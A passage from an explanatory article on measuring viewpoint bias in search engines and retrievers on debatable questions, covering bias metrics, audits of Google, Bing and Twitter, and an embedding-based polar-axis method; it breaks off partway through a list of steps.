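# Viewpoint bias in search and retrieval on debatable questions, and how to measure it without labelled documents

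## What would it mean for a search system to take sides?

Viewpoint bias in search means that a search system shows some opinions more often than others, or ranks them higher, when someone asks a question people disagree about. Researchers in information retrieval, the branch of computer science behind search engines, have worked on the problem since the early 2000s. Most of their audits examined commercial engines such as Google and Bing, but newer work also examines retrieval models that anyone can download. The problem now also affects people who don't read result pages, because many language models run a search before they answer and base their answers on the results, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

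*Understanding Viewpoint Biases in Web Search Results*, a doctoral dissertation (Draws, 2023), describes debated topics as subjects of ongoing discussion that at least some participants regard as unresolved. It then narrows its focus to those with legitimate arguments on both sides. This includes whether pupils should wear school uniforms but excludes whether the Earth is a sphere, although some people dispute it. On a debatable question, a document can be entirely on topic and still present only one side, so its viewpoint matters as well as its relevance.

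A collection might hold six good essays on the question "Does capitalism or socialism serve people better?", three for capitalism (C) and three for socialism (S). A search system could list them as C C C S S S or as C S C S C S. Someone who reads all six gets the same arguments either way, but someone who stops after three gets only the case for capitalism from the first order and both cases from the second. There are twenty ways to arrange three Cs and three Ss. Only two of them put one whole side ahead of the other, and none is perfectly even, since some essay has to come first.

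*Measuring and Addressing Indexical Bias in Information Retrieval* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2024) uses a picture of this kind to introduce DUO, a score for how one-sided a ranked list is. The list that opens with three pro-capitalist articles gets 1, the worst value, and the most balanced order of the same articles gets 0. The picture is an illustration of the score, not a finding that search systems favour capitalism or socialism. In its basic form, DUO measures the size of an imbalance but not its direction, so S S S C C C would also score 1.

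### How a ranked list is made

The query is the text a person types, and the corpus is the collection of documents the system searches. A retriever is a model that scores the documents in the corpus against the query and returns the best matches in order, as a ranked list. Ideally, the score would reflect whether a document meets the person's need. No program has direct access to that need, so the system instead computes the similarity between the text of the query and the text of the document, as Stanford University (2026) explains in its lecture slides on retrieval.

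There are two common ways to compute it. A sparse retriever, such as the long-established BM25, compares words. It represents each text as a long list with one slot for every word in the vocabulary, nearly all of them zero (hence "sparse"). It gives rare words more weight than common ones, so "socialism" in the query above counts for more than "people". It matches only the words themselves, so an essay that praises free markets for ten pages without using the word "capitalism" gets little credit for its subject.

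A dense retriever compares texts by their embeddings, which are lists of numbers produced by a language model. The model is trained to give texts with similar meanings nearby embeddings, so "free markets" lies near "capitalism" although the words differ. The retriever usually compares two embeddings by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and falls as the angle grows.

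A toy calculation shows how this procedure can produce a one-sided list without anyone intending it. In this example, each embedding has two numbers instead of the usual hundreds or thousands. The three pro-capitalism essays are at roughly (3, 1), the three pro-socialism essays are at roughly (1, 3), and a neutral query is at (1, 1). The query's cosine similarity to both groups is 0.89, so they tie. If some accident of phrasing or training moves the query very slightly, to (1.1, 1), the pro-capitalism essays score about 0.91 and the pro-socialism essays about 0.87, and the list becomes C C C S S S. A difference of about 0.04 separates the two sides completely because a ranking keeps the order of the scores and discards the margins. Real documents scatter much more than this, so the two sides usually mix to some degree, but nothing in the procedure ensures that they do.

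### One-sidedness, lean and the own-lean gap

The literature uses the word "bias" for at least three different properties, and a system can have one of them without the others.

One-sidedness is the extent to which one side, whichever side it is, fills the top of a single ranking. The idea goes back to Mowshowitz and Kawaguchi (2002), who called it indexical bias in *Bias on the Web* and defined it by emphasis and prominence, separately from relevance. Any such measure needs a norm to compare the list with. They used the pooled results of several search engines, so an engine that left out refrigerator brands the others listed would count as biased. But the pool may be skewed too, as Gezici, Lipani and colleagues (2022) point out in *Evaluation Metrics for Measuring Bias in Search Engine Results*, where they use an even split between the two sides as their norm. Ziems and colleagues keep the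 name indexical bias but use it more narrowly, for bias in the order of documents the system has already returned.

A search system has a lean if it consistently favors the same side across many questions, so a single list of results cannot establish one. In the invented example below, R marks a result that argues for the usual position of the American right, and L marks one that argues for the usual position of the American left.

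| Question | System A, first three results | System B, first three results |
|---|---|---|
| Capitalism or socialism? | R R R | R R L |
| Raise the minimum wage? | L L L | R L R |
| Stricter gun laws? | L L L | R R L |
| Public money for private schools? | R R R | L R R |

All three results in each of System A's lists take the same side, but A has no lean because two lists favour the right and two favour the left. System B shows both sides in every list, but it leans right because the right always gets two of the three places.

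Gezici and colleagues found something close to System A in real data. They sent 57 yes-or-no questions, on subjects from abortion to keeping the penny, to the news versions of Google and Bing, and paid crowd workers to label the top ten results as for, against, neutral or irrelevant. For each page of results, they subtracted the share of "against" from the share of "for". Averaged over all questions, the difference was 0.03 for one engine and 0.02 for the other, statistically indistinguishable from zero. When they averaged the sizes of the differences, ignoring their signs so that opposite skews could not cancel, the figures rose to 0.26 and 0.22. The average page had two or three more results on one side than on the other, but there was no overall lean towards "yes" or "no".

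The larger figures are averages that ignore which way each page leans, so they are zero only if every page is exactly balanced. If four or five results out of ten took a side, and each was equally likely to favour either one, the average would still be between 0.15 and 0.19. Neutral was the most common label in this study, so chance could account for a good part of the one-sidedness it found.

The same result pages did lean when the researchers measured them on a liberal-conservative scale instead of a yes-no scale. In the United States, a "yes" on legal abortion is a liberal answer, while a "yes" on the Cuba embargo is a conservative one. After the researchers recoded the results this way and left out questions that belong to neither camp, the averages were -0.14 and -0.13, both on the liberal side and statistically significant. Saying that a system has no lean therefore means little without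 specifying the scale.

The own-lean gap concerns how the person asks. It is the extent to which results shift towards the side that the query's own wording suggests. Tang, Deas and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries*, measure it with pairs of queries about the same news story. In one pair, the left-leaning query asks whether a federal minimum wage of $10.10 is a fair way to reduce inequality, and the right-leaning query asks whether it would unfairly distribute job losses. For each query they compute

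lean = (right-leaning articles − left-leaning articles) / number of results,

which runs from -1 to +1. The gap is the lean for the right-worded query minus the lean for the left-worded one. Suppose the right-worded query returns six right-leaning and four left-leaning articles, and the left-worded query returns the reverse. The leans are +0.2 and -0.2 and the gap is 0.4. Their average is zero, so an audit that looked only for a lean would give this retriever a clean bill of health, while two people with different politics would be reading different pages.

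The gap can also be negative. *Social and Political Framing in Search Engine Results* (2025), an audit of Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo, found that right-leaning queries unexpectedly returned more left-leaning sources.

### Corpus, retriever and query

A page of search results can be skewed for several reasons. If a corpus holds five essays for socialism to every one for capitalism, a retriever that ignored viewpoint would still return mostly essays for socialism. The retriever may add a preference through the way it scores texts or through other signals such as popularity. The words of the query also select one part of the corpus over another. Draws also includes presentational biases, which arise from how the page displays its results, and contextual biases.

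In *Quantifying Search Bias*, Kulshrestha, Zafar and colleagues (2017) separated the bias in Twitter's pool of tweets from the bias added by its ranking. They tracked 25 political queries during a week in December 2015 that included both a Republican and a Democratic primary debate, and scored each tweet from -1 (Republican) to +1 (Democratic) by the inferred politics of its author. A random sample of all tweets averaged 0.3, so the corpus itself leaned Democratic. They then compared all the tweets that matched a query with the ones Twitter ranked at the top. For Bernie Sanders, the matching tweets averaged 0.55 and the top results 0.71, so most of the skew was present before ranking. For Chris Christie, the matching tweets averaged 0.27 and the top results -0.14, so the ranking turned a Democratic-leaning pool into Republican-leaning results. Sorting Christie's tweets by retweets alone produced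 almost the same shift, so popularity probably explains it better than any political preference built into the ranking system.

Two searches about the same event returned results with different political leanings. The top results for "republican debate" averaged 0.53, and those for "#gopdebate" averaged 0.04. About a third of that difference came from the tweets that matched each query, which averaged 0.27 and 0.10, perhaps because people of different politics use different words for the same thing. The rest came from the ranking, which moved the first set of results further towards the Democrats and the second slightly towards the Republicans. These scores measure the politics of the people who wrote the tweets. Their politics matched the content well when a tweet was strongly partisan but hardly at all when it was mild, so a score of 0.53 does not mean that the page argued for the Democrats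 to that degree.

A retrieval model's preference is hard to separate from the balance of views in the collection it searches. In *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025) gave a small dense retriever politically controversial questions and looked at the top document for each. On a scale from -1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative), these documents averaged -0.43. A retriever with no preference would also score below zero if the collection held more liberal texts on those questions, so the score alone doesn't show that the retriever favours liberal texts. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that corpus and retriever are inseparable in this measurement. A retriever's preference can also offset an imbalance in the collection, which would bring the average close to zero even though both are biased.

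Tang and colleagues balanced their corpus by keeping only groups of news articles with equal numbers from left and right, about 17,000 articles in all. They still found that the results for left-worded and right-worded queries shared an offset from zero, which they attributed to the corpus. Equal counts evidently do not make a collection neutral; the articles on one side may be closer to the way people phrase questions. Any such offset remains in a lean. The own-lean gap is less affected, because both queries in a pair search the same articles, so the subtraction removes whatever the corpus adds equally to both results.

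### Why relevance scores do not register any of this

Developers normally test a retriever with gold documents, which people have marked in advance as right results for a query. The retriever scores higher for finding them and placing them near the top. All six essays are relevant, so all six are gold, and every ordering gets full marks, whether it is C C C S S S or C S C S C S. The test doesn't record which side an essay is on, so it can't detect a lean, however many questions it contains. It usually can't detect the own-lean gap either, because developers typically test retrievers with neutral queries, as Tang and colleagues point out, and so never try the paired wordings.

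The test collection that Ziems and colleagues built shows how relevance scores can miss viewpoint bias. Each question has eight machine-written articles, four per side, and all eight count as relevant. A retriever that ranks all eight first, in any order, earns a perfect relevance score, but its DUO could be anywhere from 0 to 1. The seven open retrieval systems they tested scored between 0.88 and 0.97 on relevance in the top ten, where 1 is perfect, and six scored at least 0.95. All seven had DUO scores between 0.57 and 0.62. How bad a DUO of 0.6 is depends on what a shuffled list would score.

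Better relevance does not bring balance either. Gezici and colleagues compared two news engines and found that 85% of the top ten results were relevant on one and 74% on the other. The more relevant engine was also less balanced between liberal and conservative results, and the difference was statistically significant on the two measures that give extra weight to higher-ranked results. The researchers could make this comparison only because crowd workers had read the articles and recorded which side each one took.

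## How is bias measured when each document's viewpoint is known?

Once people have read every document and recorded which side it takes, measuring bias is mostly arithmetic, but it requires two choices. The first is how much more a result at the top should count than one further down. The second is what an unbiased list would look like, which could be an even split between the sides or the same mix as the documents the system had to choose from.

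### Bias in the documents and bias from the ranking

Kulshrestha and colleagues used three formulas to separate the skew in Twitter's pool of tweets from the skew its ranking added. Each tweet has a score between -1 and +1. The input bias is the average score of all tweets that match the query. For the output bias, they take the score of the top result, the average of the top two, the average of the top three and so on down the page, and then average all those figures. The ranking bias is the output bias minus the input bias.

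Suppose six essays match a query about capitalism and socialism. Four favor capitalism (C, +1) and two favor socialism (S, -1), and the system lists them in the order S S C C C C.

| Results counted | Top 1 | Top 2 | Top 3 | Top 4 | Top 5 | All 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | -1 | -1 | -0.33 | 0 | +0.20 | +0.33 |

The input bias is +0.33, the average of all six. The output bias is -0.30, the average of the whole row. Subtracting the input bias from the output bias gives a ranking bias of -0.63. The ranking therefore turns a pool that leans towards capitalism into a page that leans towards socialism.

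The sign of the output bias shows which side is favoured, but opposite skews at different ranks can cancel. With three capitalist (C) and three socialist (S) essays, the order C S S S C C scores -0.01, which is almost perfect, because three socialist essays in a row offset the capitalist one at the top. Strict alternation, C S C S C S, scores +0.26 because the first essay enters all six averages, though few people would call it the less balanced page.

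The researchers took snapshots of Twitter's top 20 results every ten minutes and averaged their bias scores. Positive scores indicate a Democratic lean. For the three Democratic presidential candidates, the input bias averaged 0.38 and the ranking added 0.14. For the fourteen Republicans, the input bias averaged 0.07 and the ranking subtracted 0.18, which left the results slightly Republican. On average, the ranking moved the results for each party's candidates towards that party. Donald Trump was an exception. The pool of tweets about him scored 0.19 and the top results scored 0.29, so the ranking brought up more tweets by Democrats. The ones the researchers sampled criticised or mocked him.

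An outside auditor can compute the ranking bias only with access to the pool of matching documents. Twitter streamed its tweets to researchers, but Google offers no similar access to its web index. *Search bias quantification* (Kulshrestha, Eslami and colleagues, 2018) compared Twitter's and Google's search results and found that Google's were more favourable to the candidates, mainly because they included the candidates' own websites and social media profiles. Dense retrievers score every document in the corpus rather than selecting a set of matches, so someone has to decide which documents count as relevant before the input bias is meaningful.

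### How much more the top results count

People look at the top results more often and trust them more, so most measures give them extra weight, which is called rank discounting. The usual logarithmic discount divides a result's weight by log2(rank + 1), so the second result counts 0.63 times as much as the first and the tenth 0.29 times as much. A geometric discount gives each result a fixed fraction, such as 80%, of the weight of the one above it. The averaging in the output bias also discounts lower results, and does so steeply. The table shows how each rule divides the total weight among the results on a ten-result page.

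| Rule | First result | First three | Tenth result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discount | 10% | 30% | 10% |
| Logarithmic | 22% | 47% | 6% |
| Geometric (80%) | 22% | 55% | 3% |
| Output bias (average of averages) | 29% | 63% | 1% |

Each rule is based on an assumption about how people read. The plain count is right for someone who reads all ten results with equal care.

### Comparing shares: rND and rKL

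Yang and Stoyanovich (2016), in *Measuring Fairness in Ranked Outputs*, started from a different problem. They wanted to know whether rankings of people, such as loan applicants, place members of a protected group lower than others. Their normalized discounted difference, rND, compares the group's share of the top i places with its share of the whole list:

rND = (1/Z) × Σ (1/log2 i) × |share in top i − share in whole list|

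The sum runs over i = 10, 20, 30 and so on, and Z is the highest value the sum could reach for that list length and group size. A score of 0 means the shares match at every cut-off, and a score of 1 means the list is in the worst possible order.

On an ordinary page of ten results, the only cut-off is the whole page, where the gap is always zero. Draws, Tintarev and Gadiraju (2020), in *Assessing Viewpoint Diversity in Search Results Using Ranking Fairness Metrics*, therefore adapted the measure to viewpoints by checking the shares after every result. They also changed the discount to 1/log2(i + 1), since log2 1 is zero and the original would divide by it. Applied to C C C S S S, the calculation runs as follows:

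| Top i | Share of C | Gap from 0.5 | Discount | Gap × discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.04 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.36 | 0.00 |

The last column adds up to 1.21. No other order of these essays gives a higher sum, so Z is 1.21 and the score is 1. For the order C S C S C S, the sum is 0.62 and the score is 0.51.

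That 0.51 is also the lowest score any of the twenty possible orders can get, and a random shuffle averages 0.67. Scores are this high because the top result always belongs to one side, which adds a gap of 0.5. Gezici and colleagues raise this objection to using rND rank by rank. The problem is smaller in long lists. When Draws, Tintarev and Gadiraju simulated rankings of 700 documents, the unbiased ones scored about 0.08. A score of 0.5 can therefore mean a badly skewed list or the best one possible, depending on the list's length.

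The measure also gives a lower score when a ranking buries a minority view than when it promotes one, which is a drawback for anyone checking whether a search engine hides unpopular opinions. With four essays for capitalism (C) and two for socialism (S), the ranking S S C C C C scores 1 but C C C C S S scores only 0.67, because socialism's share of the top places can rise 67 points above its overall 33% but can fall only 33 points below it. The simulations showed the same pattern, with a score of 1 when the minority view came first and between 0.55 and 0.85 when it came last.

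Yang and Stoyanovich's other main measure, rKL, replaces the gap with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare two distributions:

D = Σ P × log(P/Q)

Here P is a group's share of the top i places, Q is its share of the whole list, and the sum runs over all groups. The divergence works for any number of groups and penalises large gaps disproportionately. If the whole list is evenly split and the logarithm has base 2, a top section entirely on one side has a divergence of 1, while one with 75% on one side, half as far from an even split, has a divergence of only 0.19. In the simulations, rND was accordingly better at distinguishing mild biases and rKL at distinguishing severe ones. The same ranking can look quite different under the two measures. When Yang and Stoyanovich ranked nearly 7,000 criminal defendants by number of prior arrests and grouped them by race, rND was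 0.23 and rKL was 0.04.

Ziems and colleagues later checked DUO against both measures. Like basic DUO, neither shows which side a ranking favours. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (2019) points out that when the target is an equal number of men and women, a version of rKL gives the same score whichever sex the ranking under-represents. Neither measure detects a skewed pool either, because both use the whole list as the standard of comparison. A page with ten essays for capitalism and none for socialism has a gap of zero at every rank.

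Both are still used, but not always in the same form. *Properties of Group Fairness Metrics for Rankings* (2022) reverses the scale so that 1 is the fairest score, and *Quantifying Query Fairness Under Unawareness* (2025) checks the shares only at ranks 50, 100, 500 and 1,000. Scores from different papers can therefore rarely be compared without recalculation.

### From two sides to degrees of support

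A label of "for" or "against" doesn't distinguish someone who wants every zoo closed at once from someone who sees the benefits of zoos but is, on balance, against them. Draws, Tintarev and Gadiraju instead use a seven-point scale from -3 (strongly opposing) through 0 (neutral) to +3 (strongly supporting). They compare the mix of the seven labels in the top i results with the mix in the whole list, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is related to the Kullback-Leibler divergence but never exceeds 1. This measure ignores the order of the categories, so it counts +3 as no closer to +2 than to -3.

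Draws, Roy and colleagues (2023), in *Viewpoint Diversity in Search Results*, went further and stopped using the whole list as the standard. Their score, normalized discounted viewpoint bias (nDVB), measures the distance from an ideal page and combines three parts:

- Polarity bias is the average label, so it is zero when support and opposition cancel out.
- Stance bias is the distance from an equal share for each of the seven labels. A set of documents split evenly between -3 and +3 has no polarity bias, but its stance bias is 0.74 out of a possible 1, because all the moderate positions are missing.
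- Logic bias concerns the reasons given. Labellers assign each document up to seven kinds of reason, such as moral, economic or functional, and the score rises if the documents that share a stance all argue from the same few.

The researchers compute each part for the top 1, top 2 and so on, with the logarithmic discount. They then take a weighted average and make it positive or negative according to the polarity.

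Draws reports the scores for 30 lists of 50 results, which two search engines returned for 15 queries about atheism, intellectual property and school uniforms. The scores ranged in size from 0.20 to 0.53, and 26 of the 30 lists leaned towards the supporting side. The scores look large partly because perfect balance is impossible. The top two results cannot cover seven degrees of opinion, so stance bias is always high there. The researchers also used algorithms to build the most balanced list of 50 they could from all the relevant pages they had on each topic. These lists scored 0.20 on average, against 0.33 for the lists from the search engines.

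Combining the parts also makes the sign hard to interpret. With equal weights, a list with a polarity bias of +0.01, a stance bias of 0.5 and a logic bias of 0.4 gets an nDVB of +0.30. If the polarity bias changes to -0.01, the nDVB becomes -0.30, although the list has barely changed. The three separate figures are more informative than the combined score.

### Google and Bing on 57 questions

The audit of Google and Bing news by Gezici and colleagues used simpler labels and a simpler measure. They took the questions from ProCon.org, a site that sets out the arguments on American controversies. They kept 57 of its 74 topics, removing any that had no yes-or-no question, had an outdated page, or got no results from one of the engines. They sent the questions to both engines in private browsing mode from an American address, usually within two or three minutes of each other.

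The researchers calculated each page's score three times: with no discount, with a geometric discount of 80% and with a logarithmic discount. Negative ideology scores indicate a liberal leaning. In the table, the logarithmic scores are divided by their maximum of 4.54 to make them comparable. The paper does not identify which engine is which.

| | Stance, engine 1 | Stance, engine 2 | Ideology, engine 1 | Ideology, engine 2 |
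|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, no discount | +0.03 | +0.02 | -0.14 | -0.13 |
| Average, geometric | +0.02 | +0.03 | -0.12 | -0.14 |
| Average, logarithmic | +0.02 | +0.03 | -0.14 | -0.15 |
| Average size, no discount | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Average size, geometric | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Average size, logarithmic | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.23 |

Only the average ideology scores differ significantly from zero, with or without the discounts. A score of -0.14 without a discount means that a page of ten results had, on average, 1.4 more liberal results than conservative. The discounts hardly change the score, so the liberal results were not especially concentrated at the top.

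Averaging stance scores can hide a political lean because "yes" is not always the liberal answer. Suppose a page on raising the minimum wage has four results for and two against, and a page on privatising Social Security has two for and four against. Their stance scores are +0.2 and -0.2, which average to zero. But American liberals tend to favour a higher minimum wage and oppose privatisation, so both pages lean liberal by 0.2.

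The finding depends on how accurately the study converted stance into ideology. Five crowd workers voted on whether liberals or conservatives would answer yes to each question, and the study used that vote to label each document's stance as liberal or conservative. A free-market conservative's article against the Cuba embargo would therefore count as liberal. The 57 questions also include whether human activity is the main cause of climate change, where an even split between yes and no would misrepresent the science. If the workers classed "yes" as the liberal answer, accurate reporting would count as liberal bias. The study also did not separate the effect of the engines' ranking from the effect of what news was available.

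### What the labels cost

Gezici and colleagues paid three workers 15 cents each to label a document. For 57 questions, two engines and ten results per page, that comes to about $510, not counting rejected work and fees. This is cheap, but it covers only the first page of results. Labelling 1,000 candidate documents per question, as a measure of input bias might require, would cost about $26,000 at the same rate. The researchers give the expense of labelling the full lists as one of their two reasons for measuring bias against an even split instead of the mix in the pool.

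The labels also depend on who assigns them. Two workers agreed on a document's stance only about half the time, and Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.35. Using experts may not help much, since Gezici and colleagues cite an earlier study of a similar task in which the kappa among experts was 0.385. Random mistakes tend to cancel out when averaged over many questions, but a political slant shared by the workers does not, so the researchers asked workers for each article's stance and not its ideology. Finer scales need more skilled labellers. In the nDVB study, experts labelled the pages, but 943 of the 973 pages had only one reader. Some documents, such as a forum thread with arguments from every side, don't fit any single label.

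Kulshrestha and colleagues labelled authors instead of reading their documents. They started from 865 accounts that other users had listed as Democrats and 1,348 listed as Republicans, then scored everyone else by which group's interests were closer to their own. The method correctly classified about 92% of the US senators it could score. An author's label can be reused across queries, but it describes the author rather than what a given text argues.

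A document's stance label is specific to one question. An article in favour of a higher minimum wage is "for" if the question is whether to raise the wage and "against" if the question is whether to leave it alone, and someone has to read it again to label it for a question about inflation. A new retriever may also return documents that nobody has labelled. *Quantifying Query Fairness Under Unawareness* estimates rND and rKL for lists whose group labels are missing, but measuring the error in those estimates still requires lists with known labels.

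## How can a program find the two sides of a question without labels?

When a language model writes an article on request for one side of a question, nobody needs to label the article, because the request already specifies the side. Ziems and colleagues used eight such articles for each question to draw a line through embedding space from one side to the other. A document's position on this line, called the polar axis, is its polarization score. A program can compute the score for any text, including unlabelled web pages.

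### Articles written to order

English Wikipedia's editors keep a list of issues that cause edit wars and disputes about neutrality. The researchers took 1,364 topics from it, including bullfighting, climate change and Beyoncé. For each topic, GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI language model, wrote ten debate questions, such as whether Noam Chomsky's linguistic theory is still relevant. The paper reports 138,000 questions, but ten per topic would make about 13,600, so the decimal point is probably misplaced. The researchers picked 3,996 of the questions at random.

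They then asked the model to write an article from each side's perspective, beginning with a heading that named the position. For the question of whether Karl Marx should be considered a revolutionary thinker, one heading described him as a revolutionary thinker and the other as a biased ideologist. A script copied the headings, and the model wrote three more articles under each. The resulting collection, WIKI-BALANCE Synthetic, has about 32,000 articles. A companion collection, WIKI-BALANCE Natural, has 4,662 unlabelled web pages from Google's top results for 452 of the questions in October 2023.

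Hired experts, including a public policy student for politics and a nurse for psychiatry, each rated 10 to 20 pairs of questions and articles. The articles averaged 4.7 or more for relevance, coherence and fluency, on a scale that appears to end at 5. The questions averaged 4.1 overall for subjectivity (having no single correct answer), but only 3.0 in religion and in sports. One of the questions, whether Edison stole patents from Tesla, is a matter of historical fact rather than opinion.

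### From eight articles to one line

Each article's embedding is a point in a space with several hundred dimensions. The program subtracts the average of the eight embeddings from each one, then uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction in which the resulting points are most spread out. If the articles form two clusters, one per side, and little else differs between them, this direction runs from one cluster to the other.

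For a new document, the calculation is

polarization score = (x − m) · u

where x is the document's embedding, m is the centre of the eight articles, and u is the direction of the axis, scaled to length 1. The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding up the products.

In the capitalism example, four articles have the toy embedding (3, 1) and four have (1, 3), so the centre is (2, 2) and the axis is (0.71, −0.71).

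| Document | Embedding | Minus the centre | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles for capitalism | (3, 1) | (1, −1) | +1.41 |
| Articles for socialism | (1, 3) | (−1, 1) | −1.41 |
| Web page A | (2.5, 1.7) | (0.5, −0.3) | +0.57 |
| Web page B | (2.5, 2.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 |
| Web page C | (0.3, 0.3) | (−1.7, −1.7) | 0 |

An essay that argues at length both for and against capitalism can get the same score as a soup recipe, because the axis measures only the difference between the two sides. A score of zero can therefore mean that a page is balanced, neutral or irrelevant.

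The plus and minus signs are arbitrary. PCA could just as well return (−0.71, 0.71), which would make the scores for capitalism negative. Someone has to look at which articles lie at each end to name the ends.

### How often the axis gets the side right

To test the axis, Ziems and colleagues split each question's eight articles into those with positive scores and those with negative scores, then compared the split with the side the model had written each article to support. Across 124 embedding models, an average of 86% of articles fell on the correct side, ranging from 73% for the worst model to 95% for the best, sentence-t5-xl.

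These figures are less impressive than they look, because assigning eight articles by coin toss would score 64% on average, not 50%. The signs are arbitrary, so the researchers count the correct articles under both possible labellings and keep the better result. A split that gets three of eight right under one labelling gets five right under the other.

| Method | Accuracy | Articles wrong, out of 8 | Share of the way from guessing to perfect |
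|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 64% | 2.9 | 0% |
| Worst model | 73% | 2.1 | 26% |
| Mean of 124 models | 86% | 1.2 | 60% |
| Averaged GloVe word vectors | 88% | 0.9 | 68% |
| Best model | 95% | 0.4 | 87% |

The test also uses the same eight articles that define the axis. PCA doesn't use the labels, so it can't have memorised them, but the test doesn't directly show how well the axis works on other articles. A stricter test would fit the axis on six articles and score the other two. Testing on web pages would be even better, but the natural collection has no labels to check against.

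The generated articles form two separate groups along the axis, with some extreme outliers, while the web pages' scores form a single hump around zero. Ziems and colleagues take this to mean that real pages are more neutral. That is plausible, but pages that differ from the generated articles in ways unrelated to opinion would also tend to score near zero. The average of zero is weak evidence of neutrality too, because offsets on different questions cancel out when the signs are arbitrary.

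### Opinion or wording?

GloVe, an older technique, gives every word one fixed list of numbers, and the version in the table averages the lists for all the words in a document. It ignores word order, so "Edison stole from Tesla" and "Tesla stole from Edison" get the same embedding. Yet it sorts the articles better than the average model. The two sides of a generated debate evidently use different words, so a program can separate them without representing what either side claims.

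Opposite opinions sometimes share nearly all their words. *ArguAgent* (2026), a project that groups school pupils for science discussions, tried OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small on pupils' answers. The model rated "Objects DO change shape" and "Objects DON'T change shape" as highly similar.

Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026) tested this systematically in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*. They took statements written by participants in online deliberations and used GPT-4o to write two variations of each, one expressing the opposite opinion in similar wording and one expressing the same opinion in different words. They made 875 of these sets and checked which variation each embedding model placed closer to the original. Ziems and colleagues also tested two of these models.

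| Embedding model | Generated articles on the right side | Same opinion placed closer than same wording |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 64% | 50% |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 83% | 8% |
| sentence-t5-xl | 95% | 48% |

When wording and opinion conflict, the best model for the polar axis does no better than chance, and the other model nearly always follows the wording. Such conflicts are rarer in ordinary text, because people who agree tend to use similar words. On the participants' real votes, the two models correctly predicted which of two statements a person would prefer 65% and 58% of the time, respectively.

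The embeddings may contain information about opinion despite the low scores. The test compares whole embeddings, which mostly reflect topic and style, whereas the polar axis uses only one direction. Blair and colleagues also fitted a small number of directions to participants' votes on each topic. In one example about keeping religion out of politics, the full embeddings gave the original statement a similarity of 0.87 to its reversal and 0.82 to a statement that agreed with the original. Along the fitted directions, the similarities were −0.74 and 0.99. So an axis of opinion can exist in an embedding space whose overall distances mostly reflect wording. But Blair and colleagues needed votes to find it, and PCA uses only the spread of the points.

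Newer and larger models have the same weakness. Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026), in *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, gave embedding models a claim with an instruction to find arguments that support it or attack it. With Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the strongest model they tried, 39.7% of the retrieved arguments were on the right topic but took the wrong side. A model that matched the topic perfectly but ignored the instruction would get about 50% wrong if supporting and attacking arguments were equally common. Extra training on pairs of opposed arguments cut the error to 2%, but on one test set it raised the share of retrieved arguments about the wrong topic from 5.6% to 12.9%, because the model now gave too much weight to words such as "supporting" and too little to the claim.

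### Why the largest difference may not be the opinion

PCA returns the direction of greatest spread, whatever causes it. Suppose four articles range from −1 to +1 in opinion and from −2 to +2 in formality, with one formal and one chatty article on each side. Formality varies more, so PCA returns formality as the axis. Splitting the articles along that axis puts one article from each side in each half, which is no better than chance.

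In *TOPol*, Gomez, Taibi and Kooistra (2025) analysed 9,986 Amazon reviews with Gemma 3 4B, a small open language model from Google. They kept only clearly good and clearly bad reviews and sorted them into 14 topics. Within each topic, their program divided the reviews into two clusters, recorded the direction between them, removed that direction from the data and repeated the process. It kept a direction only if it found the same one separately in each half of the reviews.

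In every topic, one direction closely matched the difference between good and bad reviews, although the program had no access to the star ratings. But it was the first direction found in only one of the 14 topics. Each topic had between 33 and 45 stable directions, and the others included a contrast between computer accessories and audio equipment. Since even the difference between praise and complaint seldom comes first, we can't expect PCA on ordinary web pages to find political opinion.

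The generated articles are a much easier case. The same model wrote all eight to the same instructions, and they all answer the same question, so they have fewer ways to differ besides viewpoint. This is a good reason to fit the axis on them rather than on the search results.

A simpler way to find the axis is to use the side each generated article is on, which Ziems and colleagues already know but PCA doesn't use. They could average the embeddings for each side and take the line between the two averages. In the example with formal and chatty articles, formality cancels out within each side, so the two averages differ only in opinion. This would also fix the signs, because each end of the line would correspond to a known side.

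Studies of language models' internals use the known sides more directly. *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (2025) records the numbers inside a model as it processes pairs of contrasting left-wing and right-wing statements. One of its three techniques takes the first principal component across all the pairs as the political direction. Comparing statements in pairs helps remove what the two sides share, such as the topic. According to *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026), which summarises earlier research, political perspective corresponds to roughly straight directions inside such models. This supports the idea of a polar axis, but the evidence comes from models that generate text, and a retriever's embeddings need not have the same structure.

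### Removing style from the axis

Averaging doesn't help when the two sides consistently differ in style. One question in the collection asks how the legal system can enforce copyright against piracy through BitTorrent, a file-sharing technology. The model wrote one set of articles from the perspective of the entertainment industry and the other from that of BitTorrent users. The industry's articles contain more legal language, so the axis partly separates legal writing from informal writing. Ziems and colleagues point out that a neutral Wikipedia article could then count as pro-industry merely because it uses legal terms.

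In a simplified version, each document has one number for opinion and one for legal language. The industry's articles are at (1, 2) and the users' articles are at (−1, −2). The axis runs between them, and the industry's articles score 2.24 on it. A neutral encyclopedia entry full of legal terms, at (0, 2), scores 1.79, which is 80% of the score for the industry's open advocacy.

The researchers' repair uses "distractor" articles, which imitate the style of the originals without taking a side on the question. They make them in four steps:

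1. They choose another question on the same broad topic. For an article that accuses Edison of stealing patents from Tesla, it might be how Tesla's eccentricities influenced his work.
2. GPT-3.5 answers the new question with as many words and phrases from the original article as possible.
3. It rewrites the answer without any sentences about the original position.
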